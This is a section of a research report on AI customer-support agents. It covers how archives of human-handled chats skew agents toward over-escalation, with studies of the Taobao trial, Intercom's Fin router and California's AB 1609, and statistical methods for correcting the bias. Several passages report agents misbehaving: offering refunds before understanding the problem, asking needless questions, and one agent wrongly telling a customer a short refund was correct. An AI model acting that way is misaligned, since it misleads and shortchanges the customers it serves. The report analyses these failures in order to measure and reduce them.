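People raise fewer false alarms than models when predicting whether a conversation will end in a personal attack. *Wait! There's a Way Out* (Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2026) used Reddit debates from Conversations Gone Awry, a benchmark in which half the conversations end in such an attack. Nine volunteers read the debates one comment at a time and raised an alarm if they expected an attack. In their second round, they raised false alarms in 15.6% of the peaceful debates. The best available model, which earlier researchers had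 fine-tuned for this task, raised false alarms in 36.2% of the same debates.

On average, the volunteers raised the alarm when the model estimated the risk at 61%, whereas the model's own alarms came at 72%, so the volunteers were not simply more tolerant of tension. The estimated risk fell immediately after only 24% of their alarms, compared with 61% of the model's, so they seem to have noticed when an argument was about to cool down. However, their caution also led them to miss 44% of the attacks.

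The researchers then had a language model write ten possible next replies at each tense moment, and delayed the alarm if at least eight of them seemed calm. On the full test set, this reduced false alarms from 34.3% to 26.7% of peaceful debates, but also reduced recall from 76.1% to 68.4%. Raising the model's cutoff instead gave the same false alarm rate with a recall of 66.8%, only 1.6 points lower, although the researchers had to use the test answers to find that cutoff.

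Either version would overwhelm a support desk with false alarms if few of its chats turned abusive. If 3% did and the models' error rates stayed the same, the original model would raise about 333 false alarms and 23 correct ones per thousand chats, and the delayed version would raise 259 and 21. The false alarms may arise because developers train such models only on the point just before a conversation ends, and not because the data is balanced. Kim and colleagues argue that this training teaches models to detect immediate tension, not to follow how arguments develop. *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a measure of how well models revise their forecasts as a conversation continues. Support agents also need to revise their forecasts, since a customer who starts curtly may be content after one useful answer.

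The bias from skewed examples in a prompt, described earlier, may also depend on the direction of the skew. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) gave a model that grades answers about videos four sample gradings, of which one, two or three were "yes". The paper describes the resulting bias as directional, not symmetric. Adding disputes to an agent's examples may therefore not have an equal and opposite effect to adding routine cases. The set with three "yes" gradings also had a different mix of question types, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of the verdicts.

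The experiments in *Decoupled Predictive Decision Making* (2026) are closer in scale to a real archive. They gave models between 128 and 1,024 past records, 66% to 95% of which had the same label. That label was also the most common among the new cases, so favouring it was partly justified. Newer models may resist such influence better, according to work that *BiasICL* cites.

### Misjudging what customers need

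ServiceBench, a complaint-handling test built by Ng and colleagues, uses simulated customers who reveal their problem gradually, as real customers often do. Many agents offered compensation before they had learned much about the problem.

| Model | Conversations with an offer in the first turn | Average share of details known at the first offer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 92% | 19% |
| GPT-4o mini | 63% | 21% |
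| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 31% | 26% |

Agents given all the details at the start handled the complaints better and showed more empathy. They also offered somewhat more money, so early offers are not necessarily too generous. These were general models without a company archive, so agents can misjudge needs for reasons other than an archive. Every customer in the test was complaining, so the test can't show whether agents would also offer refunds to people with ordinary questions.

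Ng and colleagues also added typical past complaints, written procedures or both to the agents' prompts. A language model scored the conversations from 1 to 5 for fairness to the customer.

| Model | No guidance | Past cases | Procedures | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.45 | 3.67 | 3.92 | 3.58 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3.50 | 3.51 | 3.90 | 3.64 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.41 | 2.59 | 2.84 | 2.49 |
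| Qwen3-32B | 2.98 | 3.00 | 3.40 | 3.01 |

Procedures helped all four models more than past cases did, and adding cases to the procedures cancelled much of the benefit. Ng and colleagues suspect that the models struggled to reconcile specific examples with general rules. Past cases also raised Llama's average offer by 80% and lowered DeepSeek's by 15%. These results show that examples matter, but not whether their base rates do, because the researchers did not vary the mix of cases.

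Ng and colleagues fine-tuned the small model Qwen3-8B on selected complaint conversations and then on pairs of better and worse replies. Its fairness score rose from 2.95 to 3.58, and the average payment it offered fell by 48%. Both stages used examples chosen to teach good habits, which an ordinary support archive would not provide. A simple follow-up test could give the trained model routine requests to see whether it now treats them as grievances.

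Agents can also misjudge what they need and ask for information they already have. Purwar and Choudhary used their two graders to label which of the agents' clarifying questions were necessary. In telecom, both graders labeled fewer than one in five as necessary. In one set of retail conversations, GPT-4.1 labeled 97% of the questions necessary and GPT-5 only 25%, so the measured size of the problem depends heavily on the grader.

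Fixed scoring rules can also record a failure when the agent did nothing wrong. In one retail task, the customer was supposed to ask about exchanging two products and then drop one of them at the last minute. A simulated customer dropped it early, so the agent had no reason to look up that product. The scoring program still recorded a failure because its list of expected steps included the lookup.

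### A direct test of the archive's effect

Researchers have not yet compared the same agent trained on a skewed archive and on a corrected one. To do so, they would need a company that had logged every contact for a period, including those its bot resolved without human help, and had labelled each case as routine or a dispute.

Suppose 3% of the contacts were disputes. The researchers could draw two archives of 10,000 cases from this log, one with 300 disputes and the other with 3,000. They would choose both the disputes and the other cases at random, so that each kind is similar in the two archives. They would then fine-tune the same base model on each archive with the same settings, and keep a copy without fine-tuning to show how the model already behaves. They should repeat the training several times, because a single run can fail for unrelated reasons, as one may have done in Truss and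 Böhm's ticket study.

The skewed archive would contain ten times as many different disputes, so its agent might learn to handle them better and escalate less. A third archive could repeat the same 300 disputes ten times. This would raise the proportion of disputes without adding information, though the model might memorise the repeated cases. Disputes tend to be longer than other cases, so the researchers would have to decide in advance whether to match the archives by number of cases or by amount of text.

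The test set should consist of new chats, with each type as common as it is in practice. A random sample of 2,000 would include only about 60 disputes. The researchers could add 440 more disputes and give each of the 500 a weight of 0.12, which would measure performance on disputes more precisely and still give the right totals.

One way to identify over-escalation is to run each chat once with the agent free to escalate and several times with handoffs disabled, using a copy of the company's systems so that mistakes harm nobody. Reviewers would then check how often the agent handled the case correctly without a handoff. At the costs given earlier, escalating a case that the agent handles correctly more than 80% of the time would be over-escalation. The company should mark compulsory handoffs beforehand so that reviewers don't have to guess whether a problem such as a locked SIM card justified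 one.

Both agents would see the same chats, which makes small differences easier to detect. If they made different choices in 100 of the 2,000 randomly sampled chats, and the agent with the skewed archive escalated 65 of those while the other escalated 35, their escalation rates would differ by only 1.5 percentage points, but chance would be an unlikely explanation.

To measure whether the agents expect conflict, reviewers could count needless demands for proof and apologies for problems that had not happened in chats with neutral customers. The reviewers should not know which agent wrote each reply. People are better suited to this than a language model, since Atreya and colleagues found that automated and human ratings agreed only about 60% of the time on empathy and frustration, compared with 79% to 92% on more factual qualities. Real messages are also safer to use than simulated ones,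 because customers played by an ordinary model may be too polite. Zhang and colleagues had to fine-tune a model before it would write realistic abuse.

To measure misjudged needs, the researchers could ask each agent, after the opening message, what the customer wants and compare its answer with what the customer turned out to need. They should ask in a separate copy of the chat, because the question might change how the agent continues.

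If the researchers also wanted to give the agents a calibrated escalation rule, they would need more labelled conversations. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) offers a guide to how many. It proves an upper limit on the avoidable loss from estimating such a rule from limited data. The limit shrinks with the square root of the number of conversations, so halving it takes four times as many. The number of observations of the rarer outcome matters most. If that outcome occurs in 3% of conversations and each conversation has ten steps, 1,000 conversations provide only about 300 observations of it.

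The differences between the agents would help identify the cause. If the agents treat the archive's mix of cases as a prior, the one trained on the skewed archive should escalate more often after vague openings but hardly more after clear ones. If that agent apologises and demands proof whatever the customer writes, it has probably copied how staff respond in disputes. If both trained agents escalate equally often, but more than the untrained copy, something else in the archive is responsible, such as staff referring most cases to a specialist.

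A cheaper version could use Shi and colleagues' method to generate two sets of transcripts from the same policy facts, with a different share of disputes in each. Both agents could then learn every rule, and no company would have to release customer data. But the customers would be artificial, so a difference between the agents might not carry over to real customers.

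## What deployed support systems show

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports on an August 2024 trial in which Alibaba tested an AI support agent on real customers of its Chinese shopping site Taobao. The trial shows how an agent changes the support archive, but it can't show how a skewed archive affects an agent, because this agent followed written procedures for standard requests.

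### The Taobao experiment

Taobao's customers first chat with a simple rule-based chatbot. Before Alibaba's trial of an AI agent, human workers took every chat that the chatbot could not settle. For the trial, Alibaba sorted these chats into standard issues, which the agent could attempt, and all others. It randomly assigned 302 of 647 workers to supervise the agent on standard chats and handle the rest themselves from 15 to 31 August, while the other 345 worked without it. The data cover the trial and the two weeks before it, and contain 680,676 chats, of which 39,432 (5.8%) were eligible for the agent.

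A chat could pass from the agent to its supervisor in three ways. One monitoring program raised an alarm when a request went beyond what the agent could do (a "technical escalation" in the study's terms). Another checked the customer's messages for frustration or doubt and triggered an "emotional escalation" when it found either. Supervisors could also step in on their own judgement.

Eligible chats became about 15% shorter, but their ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. (The paper gives 16.8% because it treats changes in log duration as percentages. The duration figures here are corrected for that.) The share of customers who came back about the same issue within seven days did not clearly change, although an analysis by hour instead of by day found a rise of 2.5 percentage points. The supervising workers' other chats became 1.8% shorter and their ratings rose by 0.09 points,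 apparently because the workers switched away from them less often. Across all chats, duration fell by 3%, with no clear change in repeat contacts or ratings. Customers rated only 17% of chats.

Wang and colleagues then matched 11,069 of the agent's 11,507 chats with similar ones that control workers had handled alone. The table shows how the agent's chats differed from their matches.

| Type of chat | Chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
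|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical escalation | 4,879 (44.1%) | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Emotional escalation | 954 (8.6%) | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| Supervisor stepped in | 1,362 (12.3%) | +10% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| No escalation | 3,874 (35.0%) | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 |

The agent handed over or lost 65% of its chats, even though Alibaba had assigned it standard issues. That rate alone doesn't show that it escalated too often. Customers whose chats stayed with the agent were no more likely to come back than matched customers who dealt with a person, but they gave much lower ratings. Whether the agent should have kept more chats therefore depends partly on how much Alibaba values ratings.

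The rows are also less comparable than they look. The researchers matched chats on what was known at the start, such as the issue, the tone of the first message and the worker's past performance, but whether a chat escalated depended on what happened later. Emotional escalations are by definition chats that went badly, while their matches include chats that went well, so some of the 0.93-point gap would probably appear even if the agent had done no harm. The same problem makes the agent look better than it should in the last row, which leaves out its chats that ran into trouble.

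### How handoffs changed the archive

People took over from the agent in 7,195 of the 11,069 chats. If Alibaba kept only those as training data, emotional escalations would make up 13.3% of the data, compared with 8.6% of all the chats.

| | All the agent's chats | Chats people took over | Chats the agent finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional escalations | 8.6% | 13.3% | 0% |
| Payment issues | 55% | 46% | 73% |
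| After-sales issues | 12% | 17% | 3% |
| Complaints | 2.5% | 3.7% | 0.3% |

The agent was much better at finishing payment chats than after-sales ones, so payment issues are under-represented among the chats that people took over. This is direct evidence that an archive of handoffs can distort how common ordinary needs appear, as well as how common conflict appears. The distortion is moderate because the agent finished only about a third of its chats. The odds of an emotional escalation rose by a factor of 1.6, compared with 3 in the earlier invented example of a selective chatbot.

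The agent finished fewer than 4,000 of the 680,676 chats in the Taobao dataset, so their absence would barely change an archive of everything that staff handled. But that larger archive would match the agent's own chats even less closely. During the trial, complaints made up 7.0% of all chats, nearly three times their share of the agent's chats. After-sales issues made up 47% of all chats but only 12% of the agent's, while payment issues made up 7% of all chats and 55% of the agent's. The selection of chats for the agent therefore created a larger mismatch than its handoffs did. The complaint category is based on a chat's subject, so it misses disputes that began as questions about a payment.

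The agent may also cause some of the conflict in the archive. A language model rated the anger in each customer's first message from 1 (neutral) to 5. The ratings averaged 1.73 in chats that later triggered the frustration alarm, 1.84 in technical escalations and 1.66 in chats that the agent finished. Customers whose chats triggered the alarm were hardly angrier than others at the start. Their frustration grew during the chat, and the alarms mostly came late.

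In one sample chat, a customer had paid 653 for a product but was refunded only 598. The agent replied that there was no problem with the refund. A worker took over, found that the refund had left out a service fee, and returned it, and the customer thanked the worker warmly. If the company files this chat as a dispute, its archive will include a conflict that a better first answer would have prevented. An agent that gives that better answer will face fewer disputes than the old agent's archive suggests.

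Staff replies after a handoff also matter for training. After taking over, workers sent an average of 8.9 messages in emotional escalations and 10.0 in technical ones. A language model scored them as taking the initiative in 44% of emotional cases and about 57% of technical ones. Wang and colleagues suspect that workers try less hard when they think a customer is already lost. A model trained to copy their replies could learn the same habit, regardless of how common disputes are in its training data.

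The effect of length depends on what the company stores. Emotional escalations contribute slightly less text than technical ones if the archive contains only the worker's part of the chat. If it contains the whole chat, they contribute more, because the customer had already exchanged many messages with the AI agent. Workers accounted for 43% of the exchanges in emotional escalations, compared with 65% in technical ones.

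### Retraining on the cases people handled

A company that retrains its agent only on human-handled chats leaves out the chats the agent resolved successfully. If it does this repeatedly, each new agent learns from the chats the last one failed to resolve. The system with help-article marks described at the start has a version of this problem.

The mix of cases in the archive can correct itself over successive rounds of retraining, so the distortion does not have to grow each time. Suppose 1,000 chats include 30 disputes, all of which reach staff. The first agent also hands over 20% of the 970 routine chats, so disputes make up 13% of the human-handled archive. After retraining on that archive, the agent hands over 40% of routine chats, which lowers the share of disputes in the next archive to 7%. An agent trained on that archive should hand over fewer routine chats. A very capable agent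 has the opposite effect. If it handed over only 5% of routine chats, disputes would make up 38% of what staff handled, and retraining on those cases could undo some of its progress.

Nothing comparable corrects the agent's idea of what it should do. If developers treat every handoff as proof that the case needed a person, the first agent's unnecessary handoffs become examples for the second. The archive contains no chats in which the agent succeeded alone, so it has no counterexamples. This error can grow over several rounds even if the share of disputes stays constant. To prevent it, someone has to judge whether each handoff was needed.

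The Taobao trial does not show whether either loop occurs in practice. It followed one version of the agent for 17 days, and Alibaba gave the agent to all workers the day after the trial ended. A test would have to follow a system through at least two rounds of retraining, ideally alongside a copy whose training data included the chats it had settled itself.

### Assistants trained on past chats

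Some evidence suggests that learning from past support chats can reduce conflict. *Generative AI at Work*, by Brynjolfsson, Li and Lindsey Raymond, examines 5,179 people who provided technical support by chat (summarised in Brynjolfsson and Li, 2024, *The Economics of Generative AI*). About 1,300 of them received a language-model assistant that suggested replies, which they could use, change or ignore. The company introduced the assistant in stages, so the researchers could compare people who already had it with people still waiting for it.

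The developers had trained the assistant on millions of successful and unsuccessful conversations, so its training data included exceptions. Even so, after it was introduced, customers became less likely to ask for a supervisor and spoke more kindly to staff. Workers resolved 14% more issues per hour on average, and those in the least experienced or least productive fifth resolved up to 35% more. Brynjolfsson and Li do not say how far requests for a supervisor fell.

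How the system used its data may explain why the failures did no visible harm. According to Brynjolfsson and Li, it learned the habits of the most skilled workers from successful conversations. When the training data shows which conversations failed, a model can learn what to avoid. Training a model only to continue old chats doesn't teach it to favor a reply that calmed a customer over one that led the customer to demand a manager.

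Alibaba ran a separate experiment with a similar assistant trained on service chats, order details and customer information. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Generative AI in Action* that workers with the assistant finished chats faster, received better ratings and had fewer dissatisfied customers. The share of customers who returned with the same issue within three days did not clearly change. Customers also uploaded fewer pictures. One would expect them to upload more if the assistant had led workers to demand more proof, but quicker diagnosis could also have reduced the number.

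Ratings fell for the workers who had been rated best beforehand, and more of their customers contacted support again. Ni and colleagues link this to disrupted routines, since these workers spent more time away from the current chat when they used the assistant. They do not attribute it to the training data.

Both studies count against the idea that any model trained on a support archive will make conflict more likely. They are weaker evidence about skew, because both assistants helped human staff with the kind of chats the staff already handled, so the training data probably had a similar mix of conversations. The danger arises when a company trains an agent on the staff's chats and then has it serve all customers. Staff also checked the suggestions before sending them and could delete a needless apology or a premature refund offer. Neither study trained a second assistant on a different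 mix of conversations for comparison.

### Fin's escalation router

Fin, an AI support agent made by the software company Intercom, uses a separate router model to decide when to hand a conversation to a person. After a customer's message, the router chooses whether to escalate immediately, offer to bring in a person, or let Fin answer. Yarullin, who works at Intercom, describes how the company built it.

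Intercom first used a general language model for the job, then fine-tuned smaller models on 100,000 examples that the language model had labelled. The smaller models reached 97% accuracy. Intercom trained the final router on 4 million examples to predict together the decision, the reason for it, and which of the client company's escalation rules applied. The router made the right decision in 97.4% of the evaluation cases. In live service it handles about 90% of cases with over 98% accuracy and passes the rest, mostly very long or complicated chats, to a language model. Fin's current product page still lists the accuracy as over 98%.

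Intercom also tested the new router against the old system on live traffic. With the new router, Fin resolved significantly more conversations, including more that Intercom counts as confirmed resolutions. The cost per resolution fell by about 3%, and decisions took half a second less. Adjusting the thresholds also reduced missed escalations. These are the vendor's own results, and Yarullin doesn't say how much resolutions increased. Still, a live comparison is better evidence than an accuracy score because it shows what happened to customers after the decision.

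Readers can't judge over-escalation from the accuracy score without the base rate and the two error rates. Suppose 50 of 1,000 decisions should be escalations, and the router is right 98% of the time, so it makes 20 errors. If all 20 are unnecessary escalations, it escalates 70 times, 29% of them needlessly. If all 20 are missed escalations, it never escalates needlessly, but 40% of the customers who need a person don't get one.

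Errors also accumulate over a conversation, because the router decides after each message whether to escalate. If it wrongly escalates 1% of the time and its errors are independent, a customer who sends five messages has a 4.9% chance of an unnecessary handoff.

The source of the correct answers matters too. Yarullin says that a language model labelled the first 100,000 examples but does not say who or what labelled the 4 million. If the labels came from a system that escalates too readily, a router could match them 98% of the time and still escalate too often. Intercom reports that its routers often made better decisions than the language model that taught the early versions. It therefore checked more than agreement with the labels, but it gives no figures.

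Two design details limit the harm a wrong prior can do. The first system could escalate on a customer's first message only if a company rule called for it. First messages are often vague, which is when a model relies most on its prior. Companies had also set escalation rules for 75% of conversations, and these rules apply whatever mix of cases the archive contains.

Intercom records the reason for each escalation, such as an angry customer, a request for a person or a company rule. If Intercom published how often each reason occurred, outsiders could separate required handoffs from those left to the router. They would also need the reasons for handoffs by Fin's answering model, which can also hand questions to a person.

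Intercom trains Fin's models on de-identified records of Fin's own past conversations, according to the product page. This should give a more realistic mix of conversations than an archive of human-handled tickets, since it can include chats that Fin settled alone. Intercom excludes data from clients with certain health-data agreements, clients whose data it hosts in the EU or Australia, and clients it has allowed to opt out. Hospitals and European firms may therefore be under-represented, and their customers may have different problems.

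### Measuring over-escalation in live service

Over-escalation is hard to measure because once a person takes over, nobody sees whether the agent would have solved the problem. The chats the agent kept are a poor comparison, since they were presumably easier. In the Taobao trial, the matched chats show how well a person would probably have done by handling the chat from the start, but not how well the agent would have done without a handoff.

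A company can get the missing results from a random audit. Suppose an agent flags 6,000 chats for handover in a month. The company picks 300 of them at random and lets the agent continue while a person watches, ready to step in before a mistake does harm. Reviewers count how many chats the agent handled correctly, treating each intervention as a failure. If it handled 240 correctly, its estimated success rate across all 6,000 is about 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 75% to 84%.

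At the earlier costs of €4 per handoff and €20 per mistake, an 80% success rate is the break-even point. The 60 mistakes would cost €1,200, the same amount the company saved by avoiding 300 handoffs, so the only extra cost would be for watching and reviewing. The agent's threshold could still be wrong for some kinds of case, because 80% is an average. If the agent succeeded in almost every delivery question but only 60% of refund requests, it escalates too many delivery questions and is right to hand over refund requests. Companies should therefore report the results for each kind of case.

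An audit should exclude handoffs that the company requires and those where the customer asks for a person or seems vulnerable. A second random sample, taken from chats the agent did not hand off, can reveal missed escalations. Reviewers need a precise definition of a handoff. The scoring rule in SCOPE, by Mazza and Levi, counts opening a ticket for a specialist or telling the customer that a person will be in touch, but not giving out a phone number or email address. An agent that tells every customer to call the helpline would therefore be scored as never escalating, even though staff still have to do the work. The rule also gives the same verdict to unnecessary and missing handoffs, so anyone studying over-escalation should count them separately.

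In a shadow run, the agent reads chats that people are handling and records what it would do, without showing customers its replies. During the Taobao trial, workers in the control group handled 15,962 eligible chats from start to finish. Running the agent silently on such chats would show which ones it would have handed over, and the sample would still include those it would have settled itself. Shadow runs work best for single decisions. If the agent would have asked for an order number but the worker apologised instead, the customer's next message answers the worker, so the rest of the chat is little evidence of how the agent would have done.

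Intercom used a related method when it examined conversations on which the old and new routers disagreed. This finds errors efficiently, because staff read only conversations where at least one router must be wrong. It cannot find cases where both routers make the same error, and there could be many of these if the new router learned from the old one's labels.

### California's rule on reaching a person

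Even an accurate measurement can go out of date within weeks. On Taobao, the share of chats about complaints rose from 5.7% in the first half of August to 7.0% in the second, an increase of almost a quarter. A new law can change the rates more abruptly and also change which cases should be escalated.

California's AB 1609 takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). The text in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) covers businesses with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and their customers who live in California. During business hours, a business must give customers a simple way to ask for a human agent. It must then make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes, or give them an appointment within one business day. It must also try to keep later waits below 15 minutes each and one hour in total.

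The 15-minute limit does not cover e-mails, web forms or voicemail, and the law exempts hospitals' health-care communications and credit reporting agencies, among others. Only public prosecutors can enforce it. The maximum penalty is $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. Companies can meet the good-faith requirement by using commercially reasonable standards designed to comply with the law, so some customers may still wait longer than 15 minutes.

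Suppose a company's agent hands over 200 of every 1,000 chats to staff, including 30 disputes. Another 40 customers ask for a person, but the agent persuades them to stay. If the agent starts handing over those 40 as well, handoffs rise by 20%, even though the customers' problems and the agent's ability haven't changed. If those 40 customers have routine questions, the share of disputes in the human-handled archive falls from 15% to 12.5%. A manager comparing the figures from before and after the change could wrongly conclude that the agent is escalating too often and that customers have become calmer.

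The law also requires companies to disclose that a chatbot is not human if customers could reasonably mistake it for a person. That may prompt more customers to ask for a person. Appointments could shift some cases from the chat archive to the phone archive. PYMNTS reports that vendors including Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are building handoffs into their AI products. Zendesk no longer charges for conversations that a person finishes, which removes one cost its clients faced when escalating.

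Old chats can also teach an agent the wrong response. In a 2026 archive, the bot may often answer a request for a person with another question. From January, a large company's agent could break the law if it copies this pattern and never arranges the handoff. Correcting how often such requests appear in the training data would not help, because the right response to the same message has changed. The company has to change the agent's instructions or the labels on those chats, and record each customer's state and the date so it can tell which rule applied.

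## How reweighting, sampling and later corrections perform

Every correction for a skewed archive requires knowing the share of exceptions in the archive and their share among the chats the agent will handle. A company can count the first in its own records, but it has to sample live chats to find the second.

### Finding the true mix

The simplest method is to have people label a random sample of all the chats the agent will handle, including those a bot settles alone, as routine or exceptions. If 30 of 1,000 sampled chats are exceptions, the estimate is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.1% to 4.3%. That can be precise enough. In the earlier example with a 20% escalation limit, the agent made the same decision about an ambiguous message whether 2% or 5% of chats were disputes. Reviewers should wait about a week before labelling, because some failures show only when the customer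 comes back.

Companies may prefer to have a language model label the chats, but then they must correct its count. Suppose an AI judge flags 12% of all chats as exceptions. Tests against human labels show that it catches 90% of exceptions and clears 95% of routine cases. The true share is then:

(share flagged + share of routine cases cleared − 1) ÷ (share of exceptions caught + share of routine cases cleared − 1)

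This gives 0.07 ÷ 0.85, or 8.2%. In 1,000 chats, about 82 would be exceptions. The judge would flag 74 of those and 46 of the 918 routine chats, for a total of 120 flags. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) takes this formula from a 1978 paper on medical screening tests and adds a confidence interval that allows for errors in measuring the judge's accuracy.

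That interval can be wide. If the judge reads 10,000 chats and people label 100 exceptions and 100 routine cases to measure its error rates, the interval runs from about 2% to 12%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the false alarm rate, because it applies to routine chats, which make up more than 90% of the total. Lee and colleagues therefore give a rule for dividing the human labels between exceptions and routine cases. In this example, the rule assigns about 168 of the 200 labels to routine cases, which narrows the interval to about 4% to 12%.

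False alarms matter more as exceptions become rarer. If only 3% of chats were exceptions, the same judge would flag about 7.5%. People's time may then be better spent counting exceptions directly. With 2,000 human labels, a direct count at that share has a margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points. Using the same labels to correct the judge gives a margin of 1.1 points, however many chats the judge reads. The two methods are about equally precise when the true share is 8.2%.

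Stratified sampling often works better than either. The judge sorts the chats into flagged and unflagged groups, and people label a random sample from each. In the 12% example, labelling 1,000 chats drawn at random from the whole set gives a margin of 1.7 points, while labelling 400 flagged and 600 unflagged chats gives 0.9 points. Reviewers would find exceptions in about 62% of the flagged chats and 0.9% of the unflagged ones, so the estimate is 12% × 62% + 88% × 0.9%, again 8.2%. A poor judge makes this estimate less precise but does not bias it, because the exception rate in each group comes from people's labels.

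Pinterest uses a more elaborate version every day to measure what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. A risk score makes suspicious items more likely to enter the sample. A language model then labels the sampled items without using the score, and the calculation weights each item to cancel its extra chance of selection. Over a year, the share of violations in these samples was 6 to 11 times the share in samples weighted only by views.

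In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, sampling in proportion to the risk score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Sampling in proportion to the score's fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because a few low-risk items carried very large weights. When the researchers made the score less accurate, the estimates stayed unbiased but the intervals widened by up to 63%. On the real site, the measured share of violations correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports. Complaint counts may be an equally poor guide to how often support chats go wrong.

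A company might measure its judge's error rates on its existing archive. Even if 30% of those cases are exceptions, the formula still gives 8.2%, because it uses separate error rates for exceptions and ordinary cases. Lee and colleagues show that two common alternatives fail when the share of exceptions in the archive differs from the share in new cases. One calculates how often flagged and unflagged archive cases were true exceptions and applies those rates to the new cases, which would give 14.4% here. The other adds the average difference between human and AI labels in the archive to the share of new cases the judge flags, which would give 11.5%.

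Even the formula assumes that the judge makes the same errors on archived and live chats, but the judge may raise more false alarms on the more complicated routine cases that reach staff. Dobi and colleagues avoid this problem by checking their model on a random part of the same daily samples.

Human labels contain errors too. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* points out that comparing a judge with imperfect labels measures how often it agrees with the annotator, not how often it is correct. Suppose reviewers miss 10% of exceptions and label 2% of routine cases as exceptions. In a random sample from the example, a judge that actually catches 90% of exceptions would seem to catch only 73%, and the estimated share of exceptions would rise from 8.2% to 9.2%. The paper gives a correction for known human error rates, but it assumes that people and the judge make mistakes independently.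 That assumption is doubtful in support, where the same ambiguous chat, such as a polite complaint about a delivery address, can mislead both.

### Reweighting and its price

Once the company knows the true mix, it can give each training record a weight:

weight = share of that kind among live chats ÷ share of that kind in the archive

Reweighting an archive from 30% exceptions to 3% means giving each exception a weight of 0.1 and each routine case a weight of about 1.39. The total weight stays the same, but exceptions now make up 3% of it. If the exceptions and routine cases in the archive resemble those in live service, averages over the weighted archive match averages over live chats.

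Unequal weights make these averages less precise, as if the archive had fewer records. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size, which Pinterest's system reports with each estimate. The formula, by the statistician Leslie Kish, divides the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of the squared weights.

| Archive of 10,000 records | Target | Weight of an exception | Weight of a routine case | Effective sample size |
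|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% exceptions, 70% routine | 3% exceptions | 0.10 | 1.39 | about 7,400 |
| 95% exceptions, 5% routine | 10% exceptions | 0.11 | 18 | about 620 |

The first archive loses only a quarter of its value because most of its records were already routine. In the second, 500 routine cases have to supply 90% of the weight, so one mislabelled routine case does as much damage as 18 would have done before reweighting.

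Dropping exceptions until their share is right gives similar numbers. It leaves about 7,200 records in the first archive and 556 in the second. But it discards 2,784 of the first archive's 3,000 exceptions, including many examples of how staff handled unusual disputes. Reweighting keeps all the exceptions, though each has little influence.

Collecting more routine cases helps much more than any choice of weights. If the company with the second archive added 4,000 random routine chats and recalculated the weights, its effective sample size would rise from 620 to about 5,500. It could then keep all its exceptions. These figures describe the precision of a weighted average, so they are only a rough guide to how much a language model learns.

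Reweighting can also have little lasting effect on neural networks. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained classifiers with different weights and found that the weights mattered early in training but had less and less effect later. This happened when a network could classify all its training records correctly, because even a heavily weighted record then adds almost nothing to the error that training is meant to reduce. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes the same pattern in transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

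Some training choices preserve more of reweighting's effect. Byrd and Lipton restored part of it with L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameter values in the network, but objected that developers would then have to tune one setting to get the effect of another. In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Wang and Chatterji (2021) attribute the loss of effect to the usual error measures, including cross-entropy, whose penalty shrinks exponentially as a model becomes more confident in a correct answer. When the penalty shrank more slowly, reweighting kept its effect. Their proof covers linear models under label shift, and their experiments also included neural networks.

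These findings concern classifiers. Fine-tuning a language model to write replies normally uses cross-entropy too, but developers often stop after a few passes through the data, when reweighting should still matter. Replies are also harder to separate cleanly than labels, because two customers may open with the same words and need different answers. A model that has seen only those words can't assign both answers a probability near 1. So reweighting probably has some effect on a support agent, which a developer could check by adding a reweighted copy to the comparison of agents proposed earlier.

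### Teaching procedures and frequencies separately

A weight of 0.1 on a dispute applies to everything in the conversation. The model becomes less likely to expect a dispute, as intended, but it also learns less about which documents to ask for and when a refund is due.

Developers can use exceptions to teach an agent the procedure and a random sample of live chats to set the frequencies it expects. This is easy for a classifier, because they can train it on the whole archive and then correct the final odds. Image recognition offers some support for treating procedure and frequency as separate problems. Intharah and colleagues describe work in which developers trained a network to recognise features from images in their natural proportions, then retrained only its last stage on a balanced mix. Rebalancing seems to affect the final decision much more than the features.

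For an agent that writes replies, developers could apply the weights only to the first reply in each training conversation, where the model's expectations matter most. By the fifth turn the customer has usually described the disputed charge, so the frequency of disputes hardly matters and later replies could keep their full weight. Developers could also store the steps for handling disputes as written procedures and let the agent look them up when it has evidence of a dispute, so that the number of past disputes has no influence. No published test appears to compare either method with ordinary reweighting.

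### Correcting a model that is already trained

Shifting the odds, as in the earlier example where a score of 50% became 6.7%, is the easiest correction. It needs no retraining, and the company can repeat it whenever the mix changes, but it is only as accurate as the estimate of the true mix.

For a yes-or-no decision, moving the threshold has the same effect as correcting the scores. Escalating above an archive score of 78% gives the same handoffs as escalating above a corrected score of 20%. In the benchmark by Intharah and colleagues, models trained on the natural mix with a tuned threshold beat models trained with artificial rare cases by about 0.04 on G-mean. However, moving the threshold leaves the stated probabilities wrong, which matters if staff read them or another program uses them to estimate costs.

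Neither method corrects badly calibrated scores. Recalibration adjusts a model's probabilities to fit the true labels of some cases. The most common method, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw scores by one number, which makes all its probabilities less or more extreme. A bias-corrected version also adds a separate adjustment for each kind of case. If the labelled cases are a random sample of live chats, recalibration corrects for both general overconfidence and the archive's mix of cases.

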